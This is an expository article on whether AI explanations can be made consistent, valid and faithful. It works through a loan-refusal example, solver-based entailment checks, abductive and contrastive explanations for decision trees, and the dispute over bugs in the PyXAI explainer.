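# Whether AI explanations can be made logically consistent and correct

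## What makes an explanation consistent and correct

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account of why the system gave that output. It may be a sentence, a list of the deciding inputs, a number for each input or a coloured picture, and either the system itself or a separate tool may produce it. Research on such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Some explanations have a form exact enough for a computer to check them as it checks a mathematical proof. Many do not, and a fluent explanation can be wrong in ways its reader cannot detect. How much a check establishes depends on which question is asked about the explanation, and the example of a refused loan illustrates four different questions.

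### Four questions about a loan refusal

A bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident of the United States who had a strong credit score, stable employment and a consistent income, because it could not determine whether the income would continue. The bank wanted to know whether it could give "insufficient income" as its reason. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) answered that it could not, because the income was sufficient and the notice to the applicant must give the actual reason for the denial. "Insufficient income" would have been short, relevant and easy to believe, but it would have led the applicant to try to earn more money, which would not have resolved the bank's concern.

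Suppose now that a program makes such decisions, by three checks in a fixed order. It looks for evidence that the applicant's income will continue, and if it finds none it refuses and stops. Next it refuses anyone with debts above $20,000, and after that anyone with an income below $40,000. It approves the rest. One applicant earns $52,000, owes $25,000 and has supplied no evidence that the income will continue. The program refuses, and the bank might explain the refusal in any of these ways:

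| Explanation | Consistent | Valid | Premises true | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program refuses everyone with an income below $40,000. This applicant's income is $52,000 and is below $40,000. | no | trivially | no | no |
| The program refuses everyone with an income below $40,000. This applicant's income is $52,000. | yes | no | yes | no |
| The program refuses everyone with an income below $40,000. This applicant's income is $31,000. | yes | yes | no | no |
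| The program refuses everyone with debts above $20,000. This applicant owes $25,000. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The program begins by looking for evidence that income will continue, and refuses anyone without it. This applicant supplied none. | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Statements are consistent when they can all be true together. An income of $52,000 is inconsistent with an income below $40,000. An argument is valid when its conclusion is true in every situation in which all its premises are true. For example, an explanation might justify refusing an application by citing the applicant's income of $52,000 and a rule that incomes below $40,000 are refused. Those premises are consistent with a refusal, but they don't entail it. If the explanation gave the income as $31,000 instead, the argument would be valid, but one of its premises would be false. That error can be found only by checking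 the application, not by studying the argument.

The explanation based on debts is harder to fault. The program does refuse everyone who owes more than $20,000, and the applicant owes more, so the refusal follows. But an explanation is faithful when it matches how the model produces its answer. This one is not faithful, because the program refused the application before it read the debt figure. An applicant who relied on this explanation and paid off the debts would be refused again.

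US lending rules require explanations to be faithful. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that combines a scoring system with human judgment must take its reasons from the component that the applicant failed. But it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" where "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. Such a phrase can name the right factor without being an argument, so an explanation can be faithful without proving its conclusion. The explanation from debts shows that the reverse is also possible, since it proves its conclusion but is unfaithful.

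Philosophers of science found the same gap in a theory that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948, which held that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts a counterexample by Wesley Salmon. All males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant; John Jones is a male who regularly takes them; therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the pills have nothing to do with the outcome. Salmon called such irrelevancies "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". One obvious diagnosis is that an explanation has to cite causes, which a valid deduction can miss. The causes of an AI model's answer lie in its computation, and a faithful explanation has to cite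 them.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness in AI research and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper describes a hypothetical tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use the tool will make better decisions because they trust the sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights reflect nothing in the model's reasoning. So neither people's approval of an explanation nor their success in using it is evidence that it is faithful. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

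Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the words that an explanation marks as decisive and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still considers measuring faithfulness an open problem, because such measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Inconsistent use of the term adds to the difficulty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some authors call a text faithful when it agrees with what the user supplied, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

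Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that an interpretation can ever be strictly faithful to a model. They argue that it only approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and must diverge from that reasoning on some inputs. They would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness. The argument is strong for a short account of a large network, but much weaker for the loan program, whose three checks anyone can state in full.

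### How a solver tests entailment

We can check whether premises entail a conclusion without knowing the subject matter. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, "Kelly is not both at home and at work" and "Kelly is at home" together entail "Kelly is not at work", whoever Kelly is. Weaker support is common and often useful. If nearly all applicants without evidence of continuing income are refused, another applicant without it will probably be refused too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* distinguishes deduction, in which the truth of the premises is enough to make the conclusion true, from induction, in which it makes the conclusion very likely, so only deduction can guarantee a conclusion about an individual applicant's case.

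Entailment concerns every possible situation, so proving it directly would require checking them all. Logicians instead look for a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In such a situation, the premises and the negation of the conclusion would all be true. *Propositional Logic*, a set of lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, accordingly states that premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion are unsatisfiable, meaning they cannot all be true at once.

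Let N stand for "the applicant supplied no evidence that income will continue" and R for "the program refuses". The premises are N → R (if N, then R) and N; the conclusion is R. To test the argument, one adds the negation ¬R (not R) and looks for a situation that makes all three formulas true. An if-then formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. With two statements there are four situations:

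| N | R | N → R | N | ¬R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | **false** |
| true | false | **false** | true | true |
| false | true | true | **false** | **false** |
| false | false | true | **false** | true |

Every row contains a false formula, so the three cannot all be true, and the premises entail R. For the invalid explanation, with its income of $52,000, if L stands for "the income is below $40,000", the premises are L → R and ¬L, and the formulas to test are L → R, ¬L and ¬R. All three are true when L and R are both false, so the premises do not entail R. That row is a counterexample. It describes an applicant with an adequate income whom the program approves, which is consistent with the premises.

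Consistency needs its own check because, under the definition of entailment, inconsistent premises entail every conclusion. If the premises already cannot all be true together, adding a negated conclusion cannot change that, so the test succeeds for every conclusion and for its opposite. From "evidence is on file" and "evidence is not on file", one can prove that the program refuses, that it approves, and that the applicant is 200 years old. The last proof takes two steps, each of which a careful reader would accept alone. Evidence is on file, so either evidence is on file or the applicant is 200 years old. But evidence is not on file, so the applicant is 200 years old. The explanation with the impossible income is "trivially" valid in this sense.

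The contradiction is easy to see in two short sentences, but one among several hundred lending rules written by different departments could go unnoticed for years. Every proof from those rules would then be worthless, even though every step was valid. Running the test on the premises alone, before adding the negated conclusion, guards against this. A single situation in which all the premises are true shows that they are consistent.

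### Why a machine can check symbols

These tests work because formulas have a fixed grammar and a fixed meaning. In propositional logic, the system used above, a formula is a letter, a constant for true or false, or a combination of smaller formulas built with "not", "and", "or", "if-then" or "if and only if". A program can always tell whether a string of symbols is a formula and how its parts fit together. Once each letter has a value, 1 for true and 0 for false, the program can calculate the value of the whole formula by arithmetic, without any judgment. "Not F" has the value 1 minus the value of F, "F and G" has the smaller of the two values, and "F or G" has the larger.

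The rules of inference depend only on the shape of the formulas, so applying a rule once can cover an enormous number of cases. A formula with n different letters has 2ⁿ possible situations. For a model with 100 yes-or-no inputs, that is about 10³⁰, far too many to list. But a program can derive R from N → R and N in one step, and the result holds whatever the truth values of the other letters.

A model can itself become a formula. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives logic three jobs in explanation: to encode the model, to supply the programs that answer questions about the encoding, and to define what counts as an explanation in the first place. For the loan program, let D stand for "debts are above $20,000". Its decisions then fit into one line:

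R ↔ (N ∨ D ∨ L)

The program refuses if and only if evidence is missing, or debts are high, or income is low. To test whether high debts are enough for a refusal, we check whether this formula can be true together with D and ¬R. The three cannot all be true, so high debts are enough for a refusal for every possible applicant. This proves the premise, taken on trust above, that the program refuses everyone with high debts. XAI researchers call a smallest set of such sufficient input values an abductive explanation. Premises about the applicant must still be checked against the file.

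The same test also shows that missing evidence is enough for a refusal, and it gives no basis for preferring either reason. The formula records which inputs lead to a refusal but not the order of the checks, so a solver using it cannot detect that the explanation from debts is unfaithful. The encoding could include the missing information if it had another letter for "the program read the debt figure" and formulas for when that happens. Whether a proof bears on faithfulness therefore depends on how much of the computation the formalization (the translation into a formal language) includes.

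Most popular explanation tools return heat maps or scores. A heat map colours the words or pixels of an input by their importance. A score gives a number to each feature, meaning a single input, so an applicant's debts might receive 0.4. There is no agreement about when "0.4 for debts" would be true or false, so it cannot be negated and tested. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, blame the habit of devising the algorithm before defining the problem. One of their examples is LIME, a widely used tool that approximates a complicated model with a simple linear one and takes each feature's importance from its coefficient. LIME was introduced without a definition of which features it would be correct to highlight, so importance is defined only by what the algorithm computes, and its output cannot be wrong by that definition.

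Haufe and colleagues construct a small example that shows why the missing definition matters. A model has to predict a quantity y from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is noise unrelated to y and x₁ = y − x₂. The best linear model adds the two and recovers y exactly. x₂ is important in the sense that the model gives it the same weight as x₁ and would predict worse without it. But x₂ alone carries no information about y, and the model's output is statistically independent of it. A reader could therefore take a bare importance score to mean that the model gives x₂ a non-zero weight, which is precise and true, or that x₂ is associated with y, which is equally precise but false. Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual uses of such scores, such as catching a faulty model or finding out what to change in the world, require the association.

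Someone can specify what would make a heat map true or false. Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which one can test by erasing the highlighted parts. Free-text explanations already have an ordinary meaning, but rarely an exact one. "Insufficient income" might mean too little to cover the payments today or too little over the life of the loan, and the mortgage case depended on that difference. Whoever translates the phrase into a formula has to choose a meaning, and if they choose the wrong one, the proof is about a different claim.

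### Solvers and proof assistants

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. If they can, it can return an example that makes them true. SAT solvers handle formulas whose variables are either true or false. SMT solvers also handle numbers, functions and other kinds of object, so a formula can include "income < 40,000" directly. Z3, which *Getting Started with Z3* describes as a theorem prover from Microsoft Research, is an SMT solver. *Propositional Logic*, another page of the same guide, uses Z3 to show that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. It follows the method described above, negating the claim and finding that the result is unsatisfiable. The problem is hard in the worst case, and a solver may take impractically long on some inputs. Marques-Silva, who helped to develop modern SAT solvers, argues that the worst case is a poor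 guide to practice. Solvers can explain large collections of decision trees, though he acknowledges that attempts to explain medium-sized and large neural networks, which began in 2019, have not yet succeeded.

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof written by a person or another program, and accepts it only if every step follows the assistant's rules. It often fills in small steps automatically. Proof assistants use languages richer than propositional logic, which can express statements about every object of some kind that no table of situations could fully cover. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) uses a proof assistant called Isabelle to check explanations in English. In one example, the premise is that a smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background,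 the conclusion is that a woman is playing an instrument, and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument". A language model translates all three into formulas, with the explanation as the axiom that for every x, if x is a violin, then x is an instrument. The model also writes a proof. In the proof, the premise gives a woman playing a violin, and the axiom implies that the violin is an instrument, so a woman is playing an instrument. Isabelle confirms each step. Without the axiom there would be no proof, because nothing else in the formulas connects "violin" to "instrument".

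### What a guarantee depends on

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as "provably correct" information that measurably helps a member of its intended audience to understand something. Much of what AI systems now return as explanation would not qualify. Information can be proved correct only against a specification, an exact statement of what must be proved, and the definition does not supply one.

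Correct calculations can produce different explanations when they define a term differently. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender with a scoring system may choose its principal reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The lender may use either the average for applicants who just passed or the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for length of residence and 12 for time in the present job. Applicants who just passed average 18 and 16, so by the first method the principal reason is length of residence, with a shortfall of 8 points against 4. All applicants together average 15 and 20, so by the second method it is time in the job, with a shortfall of 8 against 5. The statement "Length of residence was the principal reason" is therefore correct or incorrect only after "principal" has been defined.

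A guarantee also holds only for the formal version of the model and of the world around it. It carries over to the real loan program only if the program and its formula give the same output for every input. According to *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), formal explanations have to hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. To cover these impossible cases, an explanation may have to list more features than any real case requires, which makes it harder to read. Adding background knowledge as premises rules out the impossible combinations, so a shorter explanation can suffice. But if that knowledge is false, the guarantee no longer covers the people those premises wrongly rule out.

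Finally, the checker has to work. A checker is sound if everything it accepts is true, and this depends on the software as written, including any bugs. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026), the leading advocate of logic-based explanation, grants that its guarantees matter only if someone can validate the programs that compute the explanations. If a solver reports that a set of formulas can all be true together, it can provide a situation that makes them true, which anyone can confirm by substitution. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such situation exists, so the user must either trust the solver or have it produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs are well established for solvers, but they were still rare for programs that explain AI models when Marques-Silva surveyed the field in 2024. The first work covered only monotonic classifiers, in which raising the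 value of an input never lowers the predicted class.

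## Provably sufficient reasons for a decision tree's answer

A decision tree tests one feature of its input at a time. Each result determines the next test, until the tree gives its answer. The sequence of tests an input goes through is its path. Many researchers regard decision trees as self-explanatory, because anyone can follow the path and read off its conditions. Those conditions guarantee the answer, but often some of them are unnecessary, and a computer can prove which ones are.

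### A condition too many

The example in this section is a textbook tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a post in an online discussion. It tests the length of the post, then whether the post starts a new thread or follows up an earlier one, then whether the author is known or unknown. It has four paths:

| Conditions on the path | Answer | Conditions that guarantee the answer |
|---|---|---|
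| long | skips | long |
| short, new thread | reads | short, new thread |
| short, follow-up, unknown author | skips | follow-up, unknown author |
| short, follow-up, known author | reads | short, known author |

For a short follow-up by a known author, the tree answers "reads" after checking conditions on length, thread and author. It would also have answered "reads", without testing the author, if the same post had started a new thread. The short length and known author therefore guarantee the answer by themselves, and the thread condition is unnecessary. For a short follow-up by an unknown author, the length condition is unnecessary, because the tree would also have answered "skips" if the post had been long.

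Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, measured how common such conditions are. They trained trees on public datasets with two programs, one of which is designed to produce interpretable trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in that program's trees contained a surplus condition, compared with 46.9% for the other program, and in some trees the share exceeded 85%. They also examined 24 example trees printed in textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every one had at least one such path. The surplus can be large in deep trees. One path of 40 tests, some of which tested the same feature again, was reduced to explanations of five or six features.

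Better training would not remove the problem. The loan program of the previous section refuses an applicant if evidence of continuing income is missing, or debts are high, or income is low. Written as a tree that checks these conditions in that order, it puts an applicant with good evidence, small debts and an income of $31,000 through all three checks. The path lists three conditions, though the low income alone guarantees the refusal. Reordering the checks would only give a different applicant a path with unnecessary conditions. More generally, Izza and colleagues prove that any tree that correctly computes "at least one of these m conditions holds" has a path of m tests on which a single condition is enough to guarantee the answer.

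A path with a surplus condition is still a valid explanation, but it can distract or mislead the reader. In an example from Izza and colleagues, unnecessary conditions distract a physician from the symptoms that matter. Such conditions can also suggest a false conclusion. Someone who learns that the tree answered "reads" because the post was a short follow-up by a known author could easily suppose that a new thread would have changed the answer.

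### The two definitions

The formal definitions need a little notation. Let κ be the model, v the input and vᵢ the value of its feature i, so that κ(v) is the answer to explain. An abductive explanation is a smallest set X of features for which

∀x. [(xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = κ(v)]

This means that the model gives the same answer to v and to every possible input x that agrees with v on the features in X. "Smallest" means that removing any feature from X breaks the guarantee, though another set that gives the same guarantee may have fewer features.

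For the short follow-up by a known author, the set {length, author} satisfies the formula. Neither {length} nor {author} satisfies it alone, because the tree's answer is "skip" for a short follow-up by an unknown author and for a long post by a known one. So {length, author} is an abductive explanation, and it is the only one.

An abductive explanation answers the question "Why this answer?" A contrastive explanation answers "Why not another?", or equivalently "What would have to change?" It is a smallest set Y of features for which

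∃x. [(xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v)]

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and", so the formula means that some input x agrees with v on every feature outside Y but receives a different answer. In the example, making the post long changes the answer to "skips", and so does making the author unknown. Changing only the thread leaves the answer the same. The contrastive explanations are therefore {length} and {author}.

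Because the abductive formula covers every possible input, two abductive explanations of different answers can never fit the same input. If they did, the model would have to give that input both answers. Explanations from popular heuristic tools lack this consistency. In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) give the fictional example of two friends who apply for loans at the same bank. The bank's AI declines one because of an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50K and 70K, and approves the other for exactly the same reasons. The paper reports that, for some datasets and models, explanations from heuristic tools fitted inputs with opposite answers in up to 99.7% of cases.

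### How each kind determines the other

The two kinds of explanation carry the same information in different forms. A long follow-up by an unknown author shows the relation better than the short post does, because it has two explanations of each kind:

| Post | Answer | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| short follow-up, known author | reads | {length, author} | {length}, {author} |
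| long follow-up, unknown author | skips | {length}, {thread, author} | {length, thread}, {length, author} |

For the long post, the length alone guarantees "skips". The thread and the author together also guarantee it, because the tree skips every follow-up by an unknown author. The answer would change to "reads" only if the post were short and either started a new thread or had a known author.

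A hitting set of several sets shares at least one member with each of them. In both rows of the table, the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones. For the long post, {length} and {thread, author} each share a member with {length, thread} and with {length, author}, and neither would if it lost a member. The relation also holds in reverse, so {length, thread} and {length, author} are the minimal hitting sets of {length} and {thread, author}.

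To prove this, suppose a set of features X guaranteed the answer but shared no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Changing only features in Y could then change the answer while leaving every feature in X as it was, so X would not guarantee the answer. X must therefore share a feature with, or "hit", every contrastive explanation. Now suppose a set hits every contrastive explanation but does not guarantee the answer. Then some change to the features outside the set alters the answer, so those features include a contrastive explanation that the set does not hit, which is a contradiction. The sets that guarantee the answer are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations. A similar argument shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones. Ignatiev and colleagues published the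 result in 2020, building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

A program can use this duality to compute a decision tree's abductive explanations from its contrastive ones. The tree has at most one contrastive explanation for each path that leads to a different answer, so the program can list them all quickly.

The long post also raises the problem of faithfulness again. The tree answered "skips" after testing the length, without testing the thread or the author. Yet {thread, author} satisfies the definition of an abductive explanation, just as the applicant's high debts were sufficient for a refusal that the loan program had already issued on other grounds. Izza and colleagues avoid this by accepting only features that the tree tests on the input's own path, which leaves {length}. Their rule uses information about the computation that the formula for κ omits. It is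 easy to state for a tree, where the path is the computation, but it has no obvious counterpart for a model that uses all its inputs at once.

### The deletion algorithm

A program can find an abductive explanation by starting with all the features and removing those it can do without. First it encodes the model as a formula. Let S stand for "the post is short", F for "it is a follow-up", K for "the author is known" and R for "the tree answers 'reads'". The two paths that lead to "reads" give

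R ↔ ((S ∧ ¬F) ∨ (S ∧ F ∧ K))

The program then adds the negated answer ¬R and the input values S, F and K. These formulas cannot all be true, because the tree's answer for this post is "reads". Next the program leaves out one value at a time and uses a solver to check whether the remaining formulas can all be true together. If they can, the solver has found an input that keeps the remaining values but gets a different answer, so the program restores the value. Otherwise, no such input exists, and the program leaves the value out permanently.

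| Value left out | Values still fixed | Solver's result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (short) | F, K | satisfiable: a long follow-up by a known author | restore S |
| F (follow-up) | S, K | unsatisfiable | leave F out |
| K (known author) | S | satisfiable: a short follow-up by an unknown author | restore K |

The program returns S (the length) and K (the author). It has also produced a counterexample for each value it kept, which shows why that value is necessary.

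Each feature needs only one test, even though the set of fixed values changes as the algorithm runs. One test is enough because fixing more features never breaks a guarantee, a property called monotonicity. For example, the program restored length at the first step, and length is still needed after the program leaves out the thread. If the author alone guaranteed "reads", then the author and the thread together would guarantee it too, but the solver had already found a counterexample to that. A model with 100 features therefore needs about 100 calls to the solver, even though it has about 10³⁰ sets of features.

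The same loop finds a contrastive explanation if the program starts with every feature free to change. It fixes one feature at a time, releasing it if the answer can no longer change. The program returns {author} when it tries length, then thread, then author, but {length} when it tries author first.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the procedure to 1991 work by Chinneck and Dravnieks on sets of constraints that cannot all hold, and note that Valiant had already used it in 1984. Its use for explaining machine learning is much more recent. Marques-Silva writes that Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed the same kind of explanation in mid-2018 under the name "PI-explanation". They compiled models with two possible answers into a standard logical form from which they could read the explanations, but that form can be exponentially larger than the model. In early 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva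 independently proposed an equivalent definition for models with any number of answers, which they called an abductive explanation. They avoided the compilation by querying a solver directly.

### What it costs for trees, forests and boosted trees

Checking an explanation for a single decision tree does not require a solver. To confirm that {length, author} guarantees "reads", a program looks at the two paths that lead to "skips". One requires a long post and the other an unknown author, so each contradicts one of the two given features. Each check is one walk through the tree, and there is one check per feature, so the time grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. For the trees from the program that aims at interpretability, Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds to remove the surplus from a whole tree, compared with an average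 of 70 seconds to train it. But finding the explanation with the fewest features is NP-hard even for a single tree, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

A random forest consists of many trees that vote. An input follows one path in each tree, and the solver has to show that no combination of paths compatible with the fixed values produces a different winner. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees, and finding even one abductive explanation is hard in the worst case, but it is often quick in practice. ANITI (2023), an AI research institute in Toulouse, reports experiments from 2021 on forests for 21 datasets. The average time per explanation ranged from 0.02 to 2.78 seconds across datasets, and the slowest explanation took 14.64 seconds.

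A boosted-tree model adds up the numbers its trees return, and the total decides the answer, so the encoding needs arithmetic as well as logic. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) turns each path into an if-then formula, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is at least 50k, then the output of tree 1 is −1". Another formula expresses the original answer by stating that the outputs plus a constant add up to at least zero, or to less than zero. The deletion algorithm then runs as before, with the SMT solver Z3. ANITI classes boosted trees with random forests, as hard in theory but manageable in practice. Marques-Silva attributes much of the progress on such models to ingenious encodings and to MaxSAT solvers, which look for the assignment that makes as many formulas true as possible.

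### Too many explanations, or too long

The long post has two abductive explanations, and larger models can have far more. Many can remain even when explanations are restricted to the path. In a tree that Izza and colleagues trained on the coil2000 dataset, one path of ten tests had 39 explanations. All 39 are correct if the program that computes them has no errors, and the definition gives no reason to prefer any of them, so a lender could choose the one least likely to provoke a complaint without saying anything false.

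When an answer has several explanations, one option is to report the one with the fewest features. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that this is harder to compute and that, in experiments, it did not make the explanations much shorter. Another option is to list them all, or to score each feature by how often it occurs in them. For someone who wants a different answer, the contrastive explanations are probably more useful, and a tree has relatively few of them. None of these options shows that one explanation is the real reason, but a user who has the whole list can at least see that there were several to choose from.

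The other practical complaint is that the explanations are long. Chagas and colleagues found that abductive explanations for boosted trees trained on Spambase, a junk-email dataset with 57 features, had about 13 features on average. Few people can keep 13 conditions in mind. Defenders of the method can answer that the length comes from the model, since leaving out any one of those features would allow a counterexample, and that a shorter explanation from another tool would guarantee less.

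One can also weaken the guarantee and require only that most inputs with the fixed values get the same answer. This weaker guarantee is not monotonic, because fixing an extra feature can break it. Suppose, for the example tree, that all eight possible posts are equally likely and the required guarantee is 70%. The tree answers "reads" for three of the four short posts, so the length alone is enough. It does so for only one of the two short follow-ups, so fixing the thread as well breaks the guarantee. The deletion algorithm can therefore return more features than necessary. If it tries removing the author first, length and thread reach only 50%, so it restores the author. It then removes the thread, tests and keeps the length, and returns {length, author}, although {length} would have been enough.

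Another improvement makes explanations more general without making them longer. The definition above fixes each feature at its exact value in the input. If the input is a person aged 25, the explanation covers only people aged 25, even if the tree only tests whether the age is 25 or below. Izza and colleagues instead use the conditions on the input's path through the tree, so the explanation covers everyone aged 25 or below.

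### Impossible inputs and missing ones

Background knowledge that rules out impossible inputs can shorten an abductive explanation. Suppose that known authors on the discussion site never write long posts. Adding this rule, K → S, to the formulas excludes the long post by a known author, which had forced the algorithm to keep the length. The known author alone now guarantees "reads", so the abductive explanation shrinks from two features to one. The contrastive explanation {length} disappears as well, because the post cannot be made long while the author remains known. Izza and colleagues show that the computation for decision trees remains fast as long as each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then so does that one". But if a known author does write a long post, the tree will answer "skips" even though the explanation guaranteed "reads".

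Everything so far also requires access to the model, but a company that buys a credit-scoring service may see only the answers. Such a user can apply the same definition to a sample of inputs and their answers, such as the training data. A set of features is then sufficient if every input in the sample that matches the input being explained on those features received the same answer. Marques-Silva presents this as a rigorous way to explain models too complex to encode, but acknowledges that it has drawbacks.

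The most serious drawback is that explanations from a sample can contradict each other, as the two friends' loan decisions did, while explanations from the full model cannot. Suppose the sample for the example tree contains seven of the eight possible posts and lacks only the short follow-up by an unknown author. Every short post in the sample has the answer "reads", so {length} explains why the tree reads a short follow-up by a known author. The only follow-up by an unknown author in the sample is long and has the answer "skips", so {thread, author} explains that answer. Both explanations are correct for the sample, but they predict opposite answers for the missing post. A model with 100 yes-or-no features has so many possible inputs that any sample lacks almost all of them. The guarantee then holds only for the sample, and extending it to the model requires further evidence.

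### Confidence and sequences

An abductive explanation guarantees a model's answer but not the confidence of that answer. Boosted trees usually give a confidence, which depends on how far the sum of the trees' outputs is from zero. Chagas and colleagues define the minimum confidence of an explanation as the lowest confidence the model gives for any input the explanation covers. In their example, two small trees classify irises, and a petal width of 1.9 guarantees the answer "Iris setosa". The sum is −5 or −3, depending on the petal length. Since −3 is closer to zero, it gives the lower confidence, about 95%, which is the explanation's minimum confidence.

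In models trained on real data, the guaranteed confidence was often far lower. Chagas and colleagues explained 200 predictions for each of four datasets. For one class in Spambase, the model's average confidence in its predictions was 0.92, but the abductive explanations guaranteed an average of only 0.52, barely above the 0.5 at which the answer changes. They therefore modified the deletion algorithm, which had checked only whether the answer could change. The new version computes how low the confidence can fall if a feature is left out, and leaves it out only if that minimum stays above a threshold. This condition is monotone, so one pass is still enough. With the strictest threshold they tried, the guaranteed confidence for the Spambase class rose to 0.89, while the average explanation grew from 13 features to 19.

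Higher confidence does not always require more features. Depending on the dataset and the class, between 1% and 34% of predictions had another explanation of the same length with a better guarantee. Comparing guarantees is therefore one principled way for a user to choose among many correct explanations.

Other recent work applies the definitions to sequences, whose features are positions or moments in time. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) explain the decisions of finite automata, simple machines that read a word one character at a time and accept or reject it. One of their automata accepts the word "bbbbb". The third letter alone is a sufficient reason, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in that position. Someone tracing the automaton's steps might instead give the first two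 letters as the reason, because it reaches an accepting state after reading them, but this reason is longer than necessary, as is a tree path with surplus conditions.

For sequences, unlike fixed lists of features, someone must also decide before the solver starts what may replace a character that the explanation leaves free. This choice can change which characters are enough to guarantee the answer. Cuartas Granada and colleagues consider an automaton that rejects the word "ceccd". If each free position must hold exactly one character, the "e" in second place guarantees the rejection. If a free position may hold a longer string, the "e" is not enough, because the automaton accepts "abeeee", in which "ab" has replaced the first "c". The "e" then guarantees the rejection only together with another letter, such as the "c" that follows it.

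*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) explains why a record of events obeys or breaks a set of rules about time. Its example is a delivery robot that must eventually serve every request and must charge immediately after every low-battery signal. In a record of two moments, the robot receives a request at each, makes no delivery, and gets a low-battery signal at the second. That signal alone guarantees a violation, because no moment remains in which to charge. Removing it would not repair the record, because the requests would still be unserved. A contrastive explanation has to cover both problems, for example by removing the signal and adding a delivery at the second moment. Fionda and colleagues prove that abductive and contrastive explanations of such records are again minimal hitting sets of each other, and that, for records of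 fixed length, the contrastive explanations are the same as the causes of a violation defined in a separate line of research.

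## The dispute over errors in the PyXAI explainer

The guarantees described so far apply to definitions and algorithms, but users get their explanations from a program, which may contain bugs or follow a different definition from the one they have in mind. Both problems arose with PyXAI, a public Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *PyXAI*, its developers Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) say they intend it for high-risk uses and promise explanations that reflect the model's exact behaviour. They call such explanations "faithful", meaning that the model gives the same answer for any two inputs that fit the same explanation. This promise covers the model's answers but not the steps that produce them.

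In November 2025, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and João Marques-Silva published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, which reported many incorrect explanations from PyXAI. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva had helped write XPlainer and XReason, the only other such programs for tree-based models that Audemard and colleagues mention. PyXAI's developers replied on their website in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, admitting one bug and attributing most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions.

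### What the study counted as an error

The critics tested PyXAI's output against the definitions of the previous section, which fix features at their exact values. An explanation can fail those definitions in several ways, and the developers account for each differently:

| Failure | What is wrong | The developers' account |
|---|---|---|
| An abductive explanation does not guarantee the answer | Some input fits the explanation but gets another answer | A real bug, "not so frequent" |
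| An abductive explanation is not minimal | It guarantees the answer, but so would fewer features | Numerous cases, due to a different definition |
| A contrastive explanation is not minimal | Changing fewer features could also change the answer | Numerous cases, due to a different definition |
| A contrastive explanation cannot change the answer | No change to the named features has any effect | The examples disappear when users supply facts about how conditions are connected |

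A missing guarantee is the easiest of these failures to demonstrate because anyone can check it by running the model on the counterexample, without having to trust the critics' software.

### The tie-breaking bug

The admitted bug affected random forests with two possible answers. PyXAI did not apply the tie-break rule properly when equal numbers of trees voted for each answer. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) gives one such rule, under which the forest answers "positive" only if more than half of its trees do, so a tie counts as negative.

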